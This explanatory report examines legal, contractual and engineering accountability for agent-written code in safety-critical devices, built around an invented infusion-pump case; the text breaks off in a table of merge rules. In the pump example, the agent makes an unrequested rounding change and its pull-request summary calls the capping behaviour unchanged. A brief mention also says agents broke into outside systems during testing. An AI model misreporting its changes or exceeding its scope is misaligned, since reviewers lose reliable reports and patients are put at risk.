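# Who answers for code written by AI agents in safety-critical products

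## How agent-written code gets into safety-critical products

A coding agent is an AI system that plans and makes changes to software over several steps, using tools such as a terminal (a window for typing commands) and a test runner. *How developers split roles among them and a coding agent* (Ververs, Dadkhah and Prechelt, 2026) defines it as a large language model joined to a general-purpose "harness", the program through which the model opens files and runs commands. Claude Code, OpenAI Codex and GitHub Copilot CLI are examples. These tools became mainstream after Claude Code appeared in February 2025. Companies now use them on ordinary business software and on safety-critical software, whose failure can cause death, injury or serious damage. The extent of their use on safety-critical software is hard to determine.

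The laws, contracts and engineering standards for safety-critical products were developed for code written by people. Nobody can sue a coding agent, discipline it or call it as a witness, so the people and companies around it have to take responsibility for its code. Which of them is responsible depends partly on what each one did as the code went from an instruction to a working product.

### One change, from task to bedside

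In this invented example, a company makes an infusion pump, a bedside device that pushes a drug into a patient's vein at a set rate. The pump's software stores a maximum dose rate for each drug, and one routine (a short, named piece of code that does one job) keeps the pump from exceeding it. The motor can only change speed in steps of 0.1 millilitres an hour, so the existing routine rounds every limit down to the nearest step, but the code has no comment explaining why.

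Hospitals have asked to enter their limits in milligrams an hour instead of millilitres. A developer describes the task in a few sentences and assigns it to a coding agent. The agent searches the repository, the shared store of the product's code and its full history, then drafts a plan and starts editing files. Experienced developers put much of their effort into this stage. *Professional Software Developers Don't Vibe, They Control* (2025), based on 13 field observations and a survey of 99 experienced developers, reports that they typically planned before any implementation and checked everything the agent produced.

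While it works, the agent may ask permission to run a command or open a file. These actions can delete data or expose a password without leaving a trace in the finished code. People approve many of them with little scrutiny. In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) surveyed 203 users of coding agents. Of those who carefully reviewed most or all of the generated code, 61% still often approved at least one type of action without looking closely.

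In the pump example, the agent rewrites the whole routine. The new version divides the dose limit by the drug's concentration and rounds the answer to the *nearest* step. For most drugs this changes nothing. But a potent drug for a newborn might have a limit of 0.08 milligrams an hour and a concentration of 0.5 milligrams per millilitre, so the true limit is 0.08 ÷ 0.5 = 0.16 millilitres an hour. The old routine would have capped the pump at 0.1 millilitres an hour. The new one caps it at 0.2, which delivers 0.1 milligrams an hour, 25% more than the limit, and a nurse who enters 0.2 by mistake gets no warning.

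The code then goes through automated tests, which are small programs that run it on chosen inputs and compare the results with expected answers. The pump's existing tests use adult limits such as 5.0 and 12.5 millilitres an hour, which need no rounding. The agent adds a few similar tests, and every test passes.

The agent then opens a pull request, a proposed change submitted for checking before it joins the main code. The pull request shows the old and new lines side by side, under a summary in which the agent describes the capping behaviour as unchanged. A second developer reviews the change, finds it short and well commented, and clicks a button to approve it. The system records the reviewer's name and the time, but not what the reviewer understood. Once the new routine is merged into the main code, everyone else at the company builds on it.

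Safety-critical work adds checks to this sequence. According to *Generation and Verification* (Zinovyeva, Taleb and colleagues, 2026), engineers working on car software review every change, trace it to a requirement (a written statement of what the product must do) and check it against coding standards before anyone may commit it (save it into the repository's history). Our pump maker does this too. Its records link the capping routine to the requirement that the pump never exceed a drug's maximum dose rate. The link is accurate, and an auditor can use it to see which requirement the routine is supposed to meet, but it doesn't show whether the routine meets that requirement, and nobody tried a limit of 0.16.

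Release comes some weeks later. The manufacturer turns the main code into an installable version, verifies the product as a whole, assembles the evidence that regulators expect and clears the version for use. In the final step, the field update, hospital technicians load the new software onto pumps already on the wards. That software may include a few hundred other changes besides this one.

### What each party can see and control

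Seven parties contributed to the pump or depended on it. The integrator is whoever accepts agent-written code into a product, and the manufacturer is the company that places the finished product on the market. In this example, as is often the case, one firm fills both roles, but a contractor may integrate the code instead.

| Party | Can see | Can control |
|---|---|---|
| Agent provider, which supplies the agent or the model behind it | How the model behaves in general; the session itself only if the contract allows | The model, its default settings, and when versions appear and retire |
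| Developer who set the task | The instruction, the plan, the agent's requests for permission | The wording of the task and what the agent may touch |
| Reviewer | The changed lines, the summary, the test results | Whether this change goes in |
| Integrator | The whole repository and the requirements behind it | Which agents staff may use and which checks every change must pass |
| Manufacturer | The hazard analysis, complaints from the field | Release, recall and updates |
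| Component supplier, here the maker of the motor unit | Its own code, and little of the pump's | The motor's step size and the documents that describe it |
| Hospital or other operator | The pump's screen, its alarms, the release notes | Drug limits, staff training, when to install an update |

The fault is hard to assign to any one of these rows. The hospital knows that it treats newborns with limits below one millilitre an hour, but it can't see the code, and the reviewer who can may never have heard of such limits. The agent provider had the most influence over the habit of rounding to the nearest value, but it probably doesn't know that its model wrote code for a pump. A component supplier may also use coding agents on its own software, in which case the manufacturer gets agent-written code in a part it bought, perhaps without being told.

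### Four senses of "answering for" code

The question "Who answers for this code?" can mean at least four things, and the pump example shows how they differ.

One part of answering for code is having to explain it. Suppose a developer asks an agent only to change the units in dosing software, and the agent also changes the rounding. After an overdose, an investigator will want to know why the rounding changed. The developer didn't ask for that change, and the reviewer can explain what the code does but didn't choose it.

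It is easier to say who has to fix the problem. Only the manufacturer can issue a corrected version, and only the hospital can stop using the pumps immediately. The agent provider can adjust its model to improve later code, but that doesn't correct the pumps already in use.

Whether someone has to *pay* depends on law and contract, above all on product liability, the rules that make companies compensate people injured by defective products. A company can owe money even if nobody there was careless, and when someone was, an employer or insurer may cover the loss so that the careless person owes nothing.

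Someone can also be *blamed* for the code by colleagues, a professional body, a newspaper or a court. Blame tends to go to whoever's name is on record. In this story that is the reviewer, who spent perhaps ten minutes on the change and had less say over it than the developer, the integrator or the agent provider.

Developers mostly accept that they must answer for code written by agents. Ververs and colleagues studied the published accounts of four prominent early adopters from 2025, then surveyed practitioners in 2026. By 2026, agents had taken on much more of the work, while accountability stayed with humans. This finding describes how developers see their role, but it doesn't establish which human is accountable or in which of the four senses.

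### How far the practice has spread

There is no good figure for how much of the code in medical devices, cars or aircraft came from coding agents. The nearest independent number is from Wu and colleagues, who surveyed 203 users of coding agents and found that 32% worked on projects involving safety-critical systems. They recruited through LinkedIn and a paid survey platform in August and September 2026 and did not aim for a representative sample. Because they surveyed only agent users, the result is a poor guide to the share of safety-critical developers who use agents. Among developers in general, agent use rose from 31% in 2025 to 59% in April 2026, according to Stack Overflow surveys cited in the same paper, though the later survey was smaller.

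The large figures for AI use in embedded software, the kind built into a device's own hardware, come from RunSafe Security, which sells security products for embedded systems. It surveyed more than 200 professionals in late 2025 and reported that 80.5% currently used AI tools in embedded development and 83.5% had put AI-generated code into production. The second figure may be higher because some respondents who said they were still evaluating AI had already shipped its output, or because the two percentages were based on different groups of respondents. Help Net Security's *From experiment to production, AI settles into embedded software development* reports that about half called their use moderate and more than a quarter extensive. These figures cover AI tools of every kind, including ones that only suggest the next line, so they don't show how many people use agents.

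Interviews suggest more cautious use. For *Agentic AI in Industry*, Alvanakis Apostolou, Bosch and Holmström Olsson (2026) interviewed 16 practitioners at 12 companies of various kinds. Seven companies had not gone beyond AI assistants in production work. Four gave agents bounded tasks, more often writing documentation, analysing pull requests or reading fault logs than writing the product's own code. One ran several agents together, for cloud software. One of the seven companies using only assistants avoided AI-written embedded code altogether because it was too hard to review and debug. A safety-regulated company required two people to evaluate code in review.

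Sun and Staron (2026), in *Agentic Pipelines in Embedded Software Engineering*, heard from ten senior experts at four embedded-software companies. The companies were experimenting with chains of agents while keeping engineers in charge of the result. One participant, from a machinery maker, said that a developer "cannot just take the code, needs to rewrite it". *Developing a Roadmap to an AI-first Organization* (Kjellberg, Basu and colleagues, 2026) describes an April 2026 workshop at an embedded-systems company with about 20,000 employees, who could use only tools from an approved list.

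The vendor's percentages and the interviews may both be accurate. A company can truthfully report "AI-generated code in production" after accepting a single suggestion in a test script, even if it doesn't use agents on its braking software.

By industry, the evidence is thinner still:

- **Automotive.** The best evidence is a trial. Zinovyeva and colleagues, from Amazon Web Services and the car-parts supplier AUMOVIO, gave nine developers a coding agent for two weeks on live production projects. Four used it daily and four rarely. The researchers kept no record of whether any generated code was committed. Perforce's *2026 State of Automotive Software Development Report* (2026), a vendor's survey of over 450 automotive professionals, has a 71% that readers could easily mistake for an adoption rate. It counts respondents who are putting AI into their vehicles, which is a different thing from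 having AI write the vehicle's code.
- **Medical devices.** 24x7 Magazine reported a survey, commissioned by the software vendor Propel, in which 24% of device companies used AI in their product processes. That category is far wider than coding, and no good figure exists for coding agents.
- **Aerospace.** Boeing's *Shaping AI for the Sky* (2025) describes a software engineer working with an in-house "Code Assistant", one of more than 70 generative AI applications at the company. This is a company's account of itself, with no independent figure to set beside it.

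### Why the older arrangements strain

Safety engineers have long relied on trusted tools and trusted people to make a product, and a coding agent doesn't fit well into either category. They trust a tool, such as the compiler that turns code into machine instructions, because the same input gives the same output, so they can test the tool and keep a copy of that exact version. They trust a person because the person is trained, remembers the job and will usually be around to answer questions.

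Volume makes this worse, because checks designed for the pace at which people write code now have to cover more of it. Kerner (2026), in *AI coding agents are reviewing their own code*, reports a survey, sponsored by the code-review vendor CodeRabbit, of 377 engineers and engineering leaders. Half said that pull requests per developer had risen by at least a quarter since they adopted AI tools.

The code also reads well when it is wrong. Reviewers slow down for clumsy code, but the rewritten pump routine is tidier than the one it replaced. In the AUMOVIO trial, Zinovyeva and colleagues ran automatic style checkers over C functions. The best AI configuration averaged 1.22 violations of the coding rules per function, against 2.45 for code that AUMOVIO's engineers had already shipped. The researchers did not conclude that the AI's code was safer. Code scored better on these checkers if it included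 visible precautions, such as testing that a value exists before using it, and the model inserted these everywhere. The human engineers often left them out because another part of the program already guaranteed the condition. The researchers did not test whether the generated functions worked.

Most developers seem to know that code that reads well can still be wrong. ITPro reported on a survey by Sonar, which sells code-checking tools, in which 96% of developers did not fully trust AI-generated code to be correct, yet fewer than half said they reviewed it before committing. A colleague may still review the code later, at the pull request, which makes the gap a little less alarming.

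Agent-written code also has no author who remembers writing it. A human author who rounded to the nearest step could say a year later that they had thought only of adult doses. An agent asked the same question after its session has closed will reread the code and give an explanation that may be sensible but doesn't come from memory of the choice. The people who work with the code may not know the reason either. In the survey that Kerner describes, only 26% of respondents were very confident that they understood AI-generated changes as thoroughly as human-written ones, and LeadDev's *AI-generated code sparks production confidence crisis* (2026) describes developers merging code they cannot explain. These surveys cover software in general, but participants in the workshop that Kjellberg and colleagues ran, all from an embedded-systems company, expressed the same fear about their own code.

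Finally, the same instruction can yield different code on a second run or from a later version of the model, and Sun and Staron point out that this strains the determinism and traceability on which certification depends. Once merged, the pump's routine is fixed text and runs the same way every time, but the manufacturer may still need evidence about how it was written. To find out three years later whether the agent tends to make this rounding mistake, and so whether other routines have it too, the manufacturer needs the model that wrote the code. One company that Alvanakis Apostolou and colleagues interviewed had already run into this problem. It needed old model versions to stay available so that it could reproduce earlier results, which with an outside vendor is a matter for the contract. Running models on its own machines let it keep the versions it wanted, but those models were less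 capable.

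## Who is liable when the product causes harm

Suppose the rewritten pump routine is used in a ward for premature babies, and a nurse's typing mistake gives a baby the 25% overdose. The baby suffers lasting harm, and her parents want someone to pay for her care.

*Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024) replaces the European Union's 1985 directive on claims for harm caused by defective products. Both directives impose strict liability, so the injured person must show that the product was defective and that the defect caused the harm, but not that anyone was careless. Claims for carelessness can still be brought under negligence law.

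The new rules cover products that a business first supplies in the EU from 9 December 2026. The published text says "after 9 December", but Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026), a law firm's guide, reports a correction to "after 8 December", so a pump first supplied on the 9th is covered. No court has applied the directive yet, so any account of how it treats agent-written code is an interpretation of the text.

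### What counts as a product, and who counts as its maker

Lawyers long disagreed about whether software was a product under the 1985 rules. Article 4 of the new directive settles the question by listing software as a product, whether it runs inside a device or in the cloud. *Update for liability law*, a heise online article on the German draft, reports that a faulty line of code will be treated the same as a faulty physical part.

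Information is not a product, however. The preamble lists e-books, media files and "the mere source code of software" as examples. Source code is the text that programmers and coding agents write, before it is compiled. This exclusion appears in a recital, one of the numbered explanations ahead of the articles. Courts use recitals to interpret the articles, but a recital creates no rule by itself. The exclusion doesn't affect the parents' claim, because a pump running finished software hurt their daughter. It could be decisive in a claim against the agent provider.

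The manufacturer of the finished product is liable for all of it, including the parts it bought from others. So is a company that puts its own name on someone else's product. The maker of a defective component is also liable if the component made the product defective, and a component can be intangible. If any of these companies is based outside the EU, the injured person can claim against the importer or that company's authorised representative in the EU. If several companies are liable, the injured person can collect the whole sum from any one of them.

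The directive doesn't cover free and open-source software supplied outside any commercial activity, but a manufacturer that builds such software into a product is still liable for the software's defects. If an agent adds a volunteer's free library to the pump's code, the parents can sue the pump maker over a bug in that library, but not the volunteer.

Compensation covers death, physical injury and medically recognised psychological harm, as well as damage to private property and the loss of private data. National law determines whether compensation extends to pain and suffering, but it may not cap what a company owes. A hospital can't use the directive to recover the cost of removing faulty pumps from its wards, because the directive protects people, not organisations.

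### The parents' claim, step by step

The pump maker is the obvious defendant. If a contractor wrote the dosing software and supplied it as a finished part, the contractor is a component maker and the parents can sue it too. They are unlikely to sue the motor's manufacturer, because the motor moves in steps of 0.1 millilitres an hour, exactly as documented. The developer and the reviewer are employees, and "the manufacturer" is most naturally read as the company they work for.

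The hospital didn't make the pump either, so a claim over the nurse's mistake would go through national rules on medical negligence. That mistake doesn't reduce what the pump maker owes the family, because Article 13 allows a reduction only for fault by the injured person or by someone for whom that person is responsible.

The parents then have to prove the defect, the injury and the link between them. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that the public is entitled to expect or that the law requires. Courts have to consider foreseeable use, including foreseeable mistakes, and the needs of the people the product is for. The preamble gives life-sustaining medical devices as an example of products that people may expect to be especially safe. A dose limit that lets through more than the maximum dose looks defective by any of these measures. The parents' expert could demonstrate the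 defect without seeing the code, by setting a limit of 0.16 on another pump with the same software and then entering 0.2.

Many software faults are harder to prove. If a pump had simply stopped, the family might need the manufacturer's own files. Under Article 9, once claimants have shown enough to make their claim plausible, the court must order the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence it holds, as far as necessary and proportionate and with protection for trade secrets. That could include the pull request, the test results and any saved log of the agent's session. The court can also order the company to present the evidence in a form an outsider can understand.

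A company that fails to disclose such evidence faces a presumption that its product was defective. Article 9 covers only evidence at the company's disposal, so it is unclear how courts will treat a session log that the company never kept. If the agent provider holds the log and is not a defendant, national rules determine whether the parents can obtain it.

Courts must also presume a defect if the product broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent that kind of harm, or if it obviously malfunctioned in ordinary use. If technical or scientific complexity makes a defect or its link to the injury excessively difficult to prove, the court must presume it once the claimant shows that it is likely. The preamble's examples of complexity include innovative medical devices and machine learning, but using an agent to write the code probably won't be enough on its own. An expert can read the capping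 routine, which is a few lines of ordinary arithmetic, even if the model that wrote it is obscure. The manufacturer may rebut any of these presumptions.

In this case, causation could be the harder issue to settle. The baby was already very ill, and the pump maker may argue that a 25% overdose made no difference. The parents would reply that the dose should be compared with what the old routine would have allowed, which was 0.1 millilitres an hour, or 0.05 milligrams of the drug. The defective pump delivered twice that. If the injury is typical of such an overdose, the court must presume that the defect caused it unless the pump maker proves otherwise.

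The pump maker cannot avoid liability by showing that it took care. Article 11 lists the only defences available, and few apply here. No law required the company to round to the nearest step. The company also cannot argue that the defect arose after it supplied the pump, because a manufacturer that can still send updates keeps control of the product and remains liable for defects those updates introduce. It is also liable if it fails to supply an update needed for safety, but not if the hospital fails to install one.

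The company might try the "development risk" defence, which applies when the scientific and technical knowledge of the time was not enough to discover the defect. It could argue that nobody can predict what a large language model will write. But the question is whether the defect in the pump could have been discovered using the most advanced knowledge accessible to anyone, regardless of what the company knew. One test with a limit of 0.16 would have exposed the rounding. Member states may also exclude this defence, and Reed Smith report that Finland will continue to do so.

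None of these steps depends on who or what wrote the routine, so the parents would have the same claim against the pump maker if a senior engineer had written all of it.

### Whether anyone can reach the agent provider

Authorship matters much more if the parents or the pump maker try to recover money from the company behind the agent. The parents might have to do so if the pump maker has gone bankrupt.

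They could argue that the provider made a defective component, the capping routine. The definition of a component covers any item, tangible or not, that becomes part of a product. A software firm that wrote the same routine under contract would probably count as a component maker, and it would be odd if the firm could escape liability by delivering source code instead of a compiled file.

The provider can reasonably reply that its agent produced source code, which the recital classes as information, and that the pump maker turned that code into running software. It can add that it sold a general tool and never set out to make pump parts. On this view, the provider is no more the maker of the pump's software than a lathe maker is the maker of the parts its customers cut.

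Even if a court treated the routine as the provider's component, the provider could invoke Article 11, which gives component makers a defence when the fault lies in the finished product's design or the manufacturer's instructions. That defence is weaker here because the developer asked only for a change of units and the agent changed the rounding unprompted. The provider would answer that no comment in the code explained why the limits had to round down.

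Alternatively, the parents could claim that the coding agent is itself a defective product. The agent is software, the preamble treats AI providers as manufacturers, and the directive protects anyone injured by a defective product, not only its buyer. The parents would have to show that the agent lacked the safety people are entitled to expect of a tool widely known to make mistakes, and trace the injury back to it through the release decision, the review and the tests. A court might well find that an occasional wrong rounding doesn't make a coding tool defective when its users are supposed to check the output. But according to the preamble, warnings alone can't make a defective product safe.

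No court has ruled on either theory. The parents have little reason to try either one while the pump maker is solvent, because the company owes them the full amount anyway.

The provider is more likely to face a claim from the pump maker, which may want to recover what it paid. Article 14 allows the pump maker to claim against any other company liable under the directive, so its claim depends on the same unsettled questions. If that claim fails, the pump maker has to rely on national law and its contract with the provider. Under Article 15, a disclaimer has no effect against an injured person, but it may defeat the pump maker's claim.

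The directive provides for one kind of waiver between companies, in which a manufacturer agrees not to pursue a claim against a small software supplier. Inside Privacy, a blog by the law firm Covington, reports that Germany left this rule out of its draft law because existing contract law made it unnecessary. If so, a large agent provider may be able to negotiate the same protection in Germany.

### New software on old pumps

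If the manufacturer placed the updated pumps on the market before 9 December 2026, the 1985 rules still apply to them. Under those rules, a manufacturer can avoid liability by showing that the defect probably did not exist when it put the product into circulation, and these pumps rounded correctly on the day the hospital bought them.

The parents could argue that the update was a "substantial modification", which would make each pump a new product from the day of the update. Where product-safety rules set no threshold of their own, Article 4 requires that the modification change the product's original performance, purpose or type in a way the manufacturer's initial risk assessment did not foresee, and that it create a new hazard or increase an existing one. The new routine increased the risk, but a change of units probably does not alter the pump's performance or purpose.

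They could also argue that the update is itself a product, because it is software the company supplied after the deadline. This argument fits the definition of a product, but it would bring old devices under the new rules one update at a time, and a court may doubt that legislators intended that. Courts could face this question early because hospitals keep equipment for years.

Late updates are a problem for newer pumps too, because the right to compensation normally ends ten years after the product reached the market, or 25 years if an injury is slow to appear. An ordinary update doesn't restart that period, so a patient injured by one in the tenth year might have only months to sue.

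### Where the national law is late

Governments have to turn a directive into national law, a step known as transposition. The table starts from Reed Smith's survey at the end of summer 2026 and adds later news from two countries. *Neue Produkthaftung* (Januschewsky, 2026) reports that Germany's parliament passed its law on 8 October and that Austria still had only a ministry draft on 4 December. Other countries may have progressed during the autumn, and the Netherlands and Slovakia were already close to transposition.

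| Position | Member states |
|---|---|
| Law passed | Croatia, Germany, Hungary, Lithuania |
| Draft law prepared | Austria, Belgium, Cyprus, Czech Republic, Denmark, Finland, Italy, Netherlands, Poland, Slovakia, Slovenia, Sweden |
| Early steps | Bulgaria, Estonia, France, Ireland, Latvia, Romania |
| No known public steps | Greece, Luxembourg, Malta, Portugal, Spain |

If a country is late in implementing the new directive, its existing law still applies. If Spain is late, for example, parents in Madrid would sue the pump maker under current Spanish law, which follows the 1985 directive. Spanish judges must interpret that law in line with the new directive as far as they can, but they can't use the directive to impose a duty on a private company if national law doesn't contain that duty.

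The old law may be enough for the pump itself, since the pump is a physical product with software inside. But the parents would not get the new law's help with evidence or its stricter rules on updates. If they lost their compensation as a result, they could try suing the state under a principle the EU's Court of Justice established in *Francovich* (1991).

The European Commission can also act against governments that miss a directive's deadline. In cases about other directives, the first step was a formal letter giving governments two months to reply, according to The Brussels Times' *EU targets majority of member states for missed deadlines on key reforms* (2026). This puts pressure on a government but does not compensate an injured family.

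Claimants' chances will vary somewhat even among countries with new laws. According to Reed Smith, Finland and Sweden have drafted less demanding wording for when proof is too difficult, though the firm questions whether the directive permits it. Inside Privacy found that Denmark's draft would allow courts to order a company to compile new documents from existing information, while Finland's would let them decide only how existing evidence is presented. This difference could matter a great deal for software, because an outsider can learn very little from a raw repository.

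### The AI liability law that the Commission withdrew

In 2022 the Commission proposed a companion law, the AI Liability Directive, for claims based on fault. It would have let courts order companies to disclose evidence about high-risk AI systems. If a claimant proved that a company had breached a duty of care, and met some further conditions, the court would have presumed that this fault led to the AI system's harmful output. The Commission withdrew the proposal in 2025 as part of a drive to simplify EU law and make Europe more competitive (Stanciuc, 2026, *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*).

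It would have done little to help the parents against the pump maker, which they can sue without proving fault. It might have helped them against the agent provider, because the faulty routine was an AI system's output.

The European Parliament debated AI liability on 22 October 2026, after AI agents had broken into outside organisations' systems during testing. Alex Agius Saliba, a Maltese Socialist, called the directive's withdrawal "a big mistake" and asked for it to be brought back. Kim van Sparrentak, a Dutch Green, wanted AI companies to face the same liability as other manufacturers: "If a phone charger explodes in your house, we never call it innovative." She also wanted a new law on AI testing and development.

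Arba Kokalari, a Swedish centre-right member, replied that the AI Act already gives Europe a full set of rules. *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026) reports that Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's head of technology policy, had made the same argument a week earlier. The disagreement does not follow party lines exactly. Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on AI governance, told Jahangir that Axel Voss, also of the centre-right, is among the members who see gaps in the law.

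The AI Act is new and still needs enforcing, as Kokalari and Virkkunen say, but it works through duties and fines and gives an injured person no right to compensation, so their answer leaves open who pays. From 9 December, strict liability covers software as well as chargers, which weakens the charger comparison. It still excludes harm to businesses, purely financial loss, and harm that an AI system does before its maker has put it on the market. It therefore covers an injury from a pump but not the break-ins during testing.

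### What the AI Act and the Cyber Resilience Act add

Using AI to write some of a pump's code doesn't make the pump an AI system. The capping routine does fixed arithmetic, so the AI Act's requirements for high-risk AI do not apply to it. They could apply to a pump that used a trained model to suggest doses, although Stanciuc notes that recent amendments have delayed a core part of the Act.

The Act also places duties on companies that supply general-purpose models, including the models inside coding agents. Since 2 August 2026, the EU's AI Office has been able to demand information from these companies and fine them. The companies must give technical documentation to firms that build the model into their own AI systems. This duty does not cover a pump maker that only uses an agent to write ordinary code, so the pump maker would have to ask for the documentation in its contract.

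The Cyber Resilience Act covers the security of connected hardware and software. Since 11 September 2026, manufacturers have had to report severe security incidents and any vulnerability that attackers are actively exploiting. They must send an early warning within 24 hours and a fuller notification within 72. Most of the Act's other duties begin in December 2027, including the duty to take care when choosing components from outside suppliers. *CRA-Gesetz* (Löw, 2026) reported that Germany's federal cybersecurity agency will be able to have insecure products taken off the market.

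These duties are the same whether a person or an agent wrote the vulnerable code. But the Act exempts medical devices, type-approved road vehicles and certified aviation products, which have their own rules. It therefore applies to agent-written code in a home heating controller but not in the infusion pump. Even in the controller, a rounding error would be reportable only if it had security consequences.

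The Act can still affect who pays. Once its security requirements apply, a claimant can ask the court to presume that a heating controller was defective. The claimant must show that the controller did not meet one of the requirements and that this requirement was meant to prevent the harm in question.

### The United Kingdom and the United States

British law still follows the 1985 model. The Consumer Protection Act 1987 defines a product as goods or electricity, which covers a pump with software inside it but may not cover standalone software. In 2025 the Law Commission of England and Wales, which advises on law reform, announced a review of whether the Act suits digital products and AI. Any change would need legislation. Northern Ireland, however, has to implement the new EU directive by 9 December 2026 (CMS, *Transposition Time Updates*, 2026), so the same pump could be subject to the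 new rules there and the old ones in Great Britain.

In the United States, product liability is mostly state law. Courts generally treat software inside a device as part of the device, but they disagree about whether software on its own is a product. The *Restatement (Third) of Torts*, an influential summary of the law, defines a product as tangible property or anything else that people distribute and use in a similar way. Some courts separate ideas from working products, much as the EU directive separates information from software. In 2025 a federal judge in Florida allowed product liability claims against the chatbot company Character.AI to proceed over the app's design, but not over the ideas its chatbot expressed. A claim against an agent provider could raise a similar question about whether source code counts as ideas or as a working product.

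In many states, American parents suing the pump maker would have to show that a reasonable alternative design existed, and the old routine would be a good example. In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), the Supreme Court held that federal law bars most state claims over medical devices that have passed the Food and Drug Administration's full premarket approval process. Infusion pumps usually reach the market by a shorter route, based on similarity to an existing device, and federal law generally does not block claims over devices cleared that way.

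Law360's *Product Liability's Regulatory & Legislative Recap So Far* reports that US lawmakers proposed a range of AI safeguards over the summer and early autumn of 2026. An earlier bill, the AI LEAD Act, bears directly on agent providers because it would class AI systems as products and create a federal right to sue over defective ones. Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced it in September 2025. Senator Cynthia Lummis's RISE Act, from June 2025, would instead shield AI developers from some lawsuits over errors in professional work if they publish details of their models. Both bills lapse in January 2027 unless Congress passes them first.

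No known judgment or lawsuit in Europe or the United States has yet depended on the fact that an AI wrote a product's code, so the useful precedents concern code that people wrote. In 2013 an Oklahoma jury awarded $3 million against Toyota over a fatal crash in which a car accelerated unexpectedly. A software expert who examined the source code testified to faults in the throttle control, and the verdict did not depend on which engineer had written the code.

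## What coding-tool contracts and repository controls leave to the user

If the pump maker pays the baby's family and then tries to recover the money from the agent provider, the contract between the two companies will probably determine how much it gets. That contract is often a standard set of terms that someone accepted online. It usually makes the customer responsible for checking the agent's code. A company relies on the settings of its repository and of the agent to make sure that check happens.

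### Who owns the code and who has to check it

*Accountable Agents in Software Engineering* (Treude, 2026) compared 14 policy documents for nine AI coding tools, including ChatGPT, GitHub Copilot, Claude and Cursor, as they stood in February 2026. Two researchers read the documents independently and sorted the clauses by subject: ownership, responsibility and liability, use of customers' data, and delegated work. They discussed unclear cases until they agreed.

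Under the basic terms shared by all nine providers, users get the rights to what the tool produces and answer for whether it is correct and lawful. OpenAI, for example, assigns its rights in the output to the user, who must evaluate it for accuracy, with human review where appropriate. Treude thinks this arrangement makes sense for a tool that assists a closely involved person. It fits less well when an agent plans and carries out a long series of changes, because the terms treat all of that as the user's own use of the tool.

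Providers differ more in how they divide the cost of a legal claim. Several ask the user for an indemnity, a promise to cover the provider's losses if someone else sues. JetBrains's covers claims relating to the user's inputs and outputs, and Replit's covers any loss that results from using its platform. Anthropic's consumer terms cap its total liability at $100 or what the user has paid, whichever is greater. OpenAI indemnifies enterprise customers for output, but not if they disabled or ignored relevant citation, filtering or safety features. It offers no indemnity for beta services.

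### What a manufacturer gets under business terms

Many of those documents apply to individual users, while a manufacturer would normally buy under business terms, which protect the customer better on copyright but not much better on faulty code. Under Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service*, the customer must evaluate whether output suits its purpose. Anthropic supplies the output "as is", without a warranty that it is accurate. Neither company is liable to the other for more than the fees the customer paid in the previous 12 months, or for any indirect or consequential losses.

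Suppose the pump maker spent €80,000 on the agent last year and owes the family €4 million. Under the terms, an arbitrator in Dublin hears disputes with European customers. Even if the arbitrator found the provider at fault, the cap would limit the award to €80,000, or 2% of the loss. The provider could also argue that compensation paid to a third party is an indirect loss, and if that argument succeeded, the award would be zero. The cap expressly covers negligence and strict product liability, as far as the governing law allows, but it doesn't limit the family's own claim.

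Anthropic promises to defend business customers against claims that the output infringes someone's intellectual property, and the cap doesn't apply to that promise. It makes no similar promise for injury claims. The intellectual property promise also excludes claims that arise from the customer's changes to the output or from combining it with other technology, and a company that builds agent-written code into a pump routinely does both.

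GitHub's terms depend on who is buying. Individual users must review, test and validate output before using it, and they must indemnify GitHub against claims over output they build into their products. A freelancer who wrote the capping routine on a personal Copilot account could therefore owe GitHub its legal costs if the family sued GitHub. Under GitHub's *Customer Terms*, companies that buy directly get a separate set of documents, and a Microsoft agreement replaces the general terms for those that buy through Microsoft. The Copilot section of Microsoft's *GitHub Offerings* covers data handling and contains no duty to check output, although Microsoft's general licence terms also apply.

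Business customers also get more protection against copyright claims. Microsoft agrees to defend them against certain intellectual property claims over output. For services with adjustable safety systems, Microsoft's *Customer Copyright Commitment Required Mitigations* requires them to have put a list of safeguards in place first. GitHub's *Defense of third-party claims added for volume licensing customers* (2025) announced that business customers, but not individual users, would get indemnity for features still in preview, without the usual cap.

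Farrag and Saber (2026), in *Where Accountability Lives*, searched the contracts for 21 terms that express a duty to check. They found nine in GitHub's terms for individuals and none in its 951-word AI terms for businesses. The omission is a little odd because other companies' business contracts include such a duty. Anthropic's consumer and business terms contain six each, and Sourcegraph's AI terms, which are shorter than GitHub's, make business customers "solely responsible for reviewing and validating any Outputs before use". A general practice of leaving such duties to commercial law therefore does not seem to explain the omission. A manufacturer using GitHub's tools may still have a duty to check, since other law can impose one whether or not the contract mentions it.

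### Whether anything forces a check, and who performs it

Farrag and Saber also compared the contracts with the product manuals. On 16 August 2026 they archived 121 items, 107 of them distinct documents. These were the documentation for four tools (GitHub's Copilot cloud agent, Devin, Cursor and Claude Code), the repository controls that apply to all four, and 18 policy documents from seven providers. They followed a change through nine events: assigning the task, approving a plan, writing the change, opening the pull request, running automated checks, review, approval, merge and deployment. For each event they looked for answers on five points:

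- authority: who may act
- execution: who acted, and under what name
- verification: who must check, and whether anything forces the check
- consequence: whom the terms make responsible for the output
- record: what trace remains

The contracts assign responsibility for output in general and do not address individual events. They use the word "approval" only for matters such as consent to a legal settlement.

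The manuals contain far more detail. Farrag and Saber first tried to rank each check on one scale, from enforced to advised to absent, but one of Cursor's products didn't fit. They then asked separately whether the product blocks further progress until the check has happened and whether a person performs it. Mandatory approval by a colleague and a required automated test both block a change, but only the approval involves a check by a person. A bot that comments on every pull request also checks without a person, but nobody has to wait for it or act on what it finds. The table applies both questions to each tool's merge rule.

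| Tool | Documented rule at merge | Forces a check? | Who performs it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copilot cloud agent | The agent cannot approve or merge its own pull request | Yes | A person |
| Claude Code in auto mode | The tool blocks the merge of a pull request no human has approved, unless a person overrides the block | Yes | A person |
| Claude Code in other modes | Advice to review changes before merging | No | A person, if anyone |
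| Devin | Advice to have a human review; merge and auto-merge buttons | No | A person, if anyone |
| Cursor with PR Routing & Approval | The agent approves changes up to a chosen level of risk | Yes | The agent |

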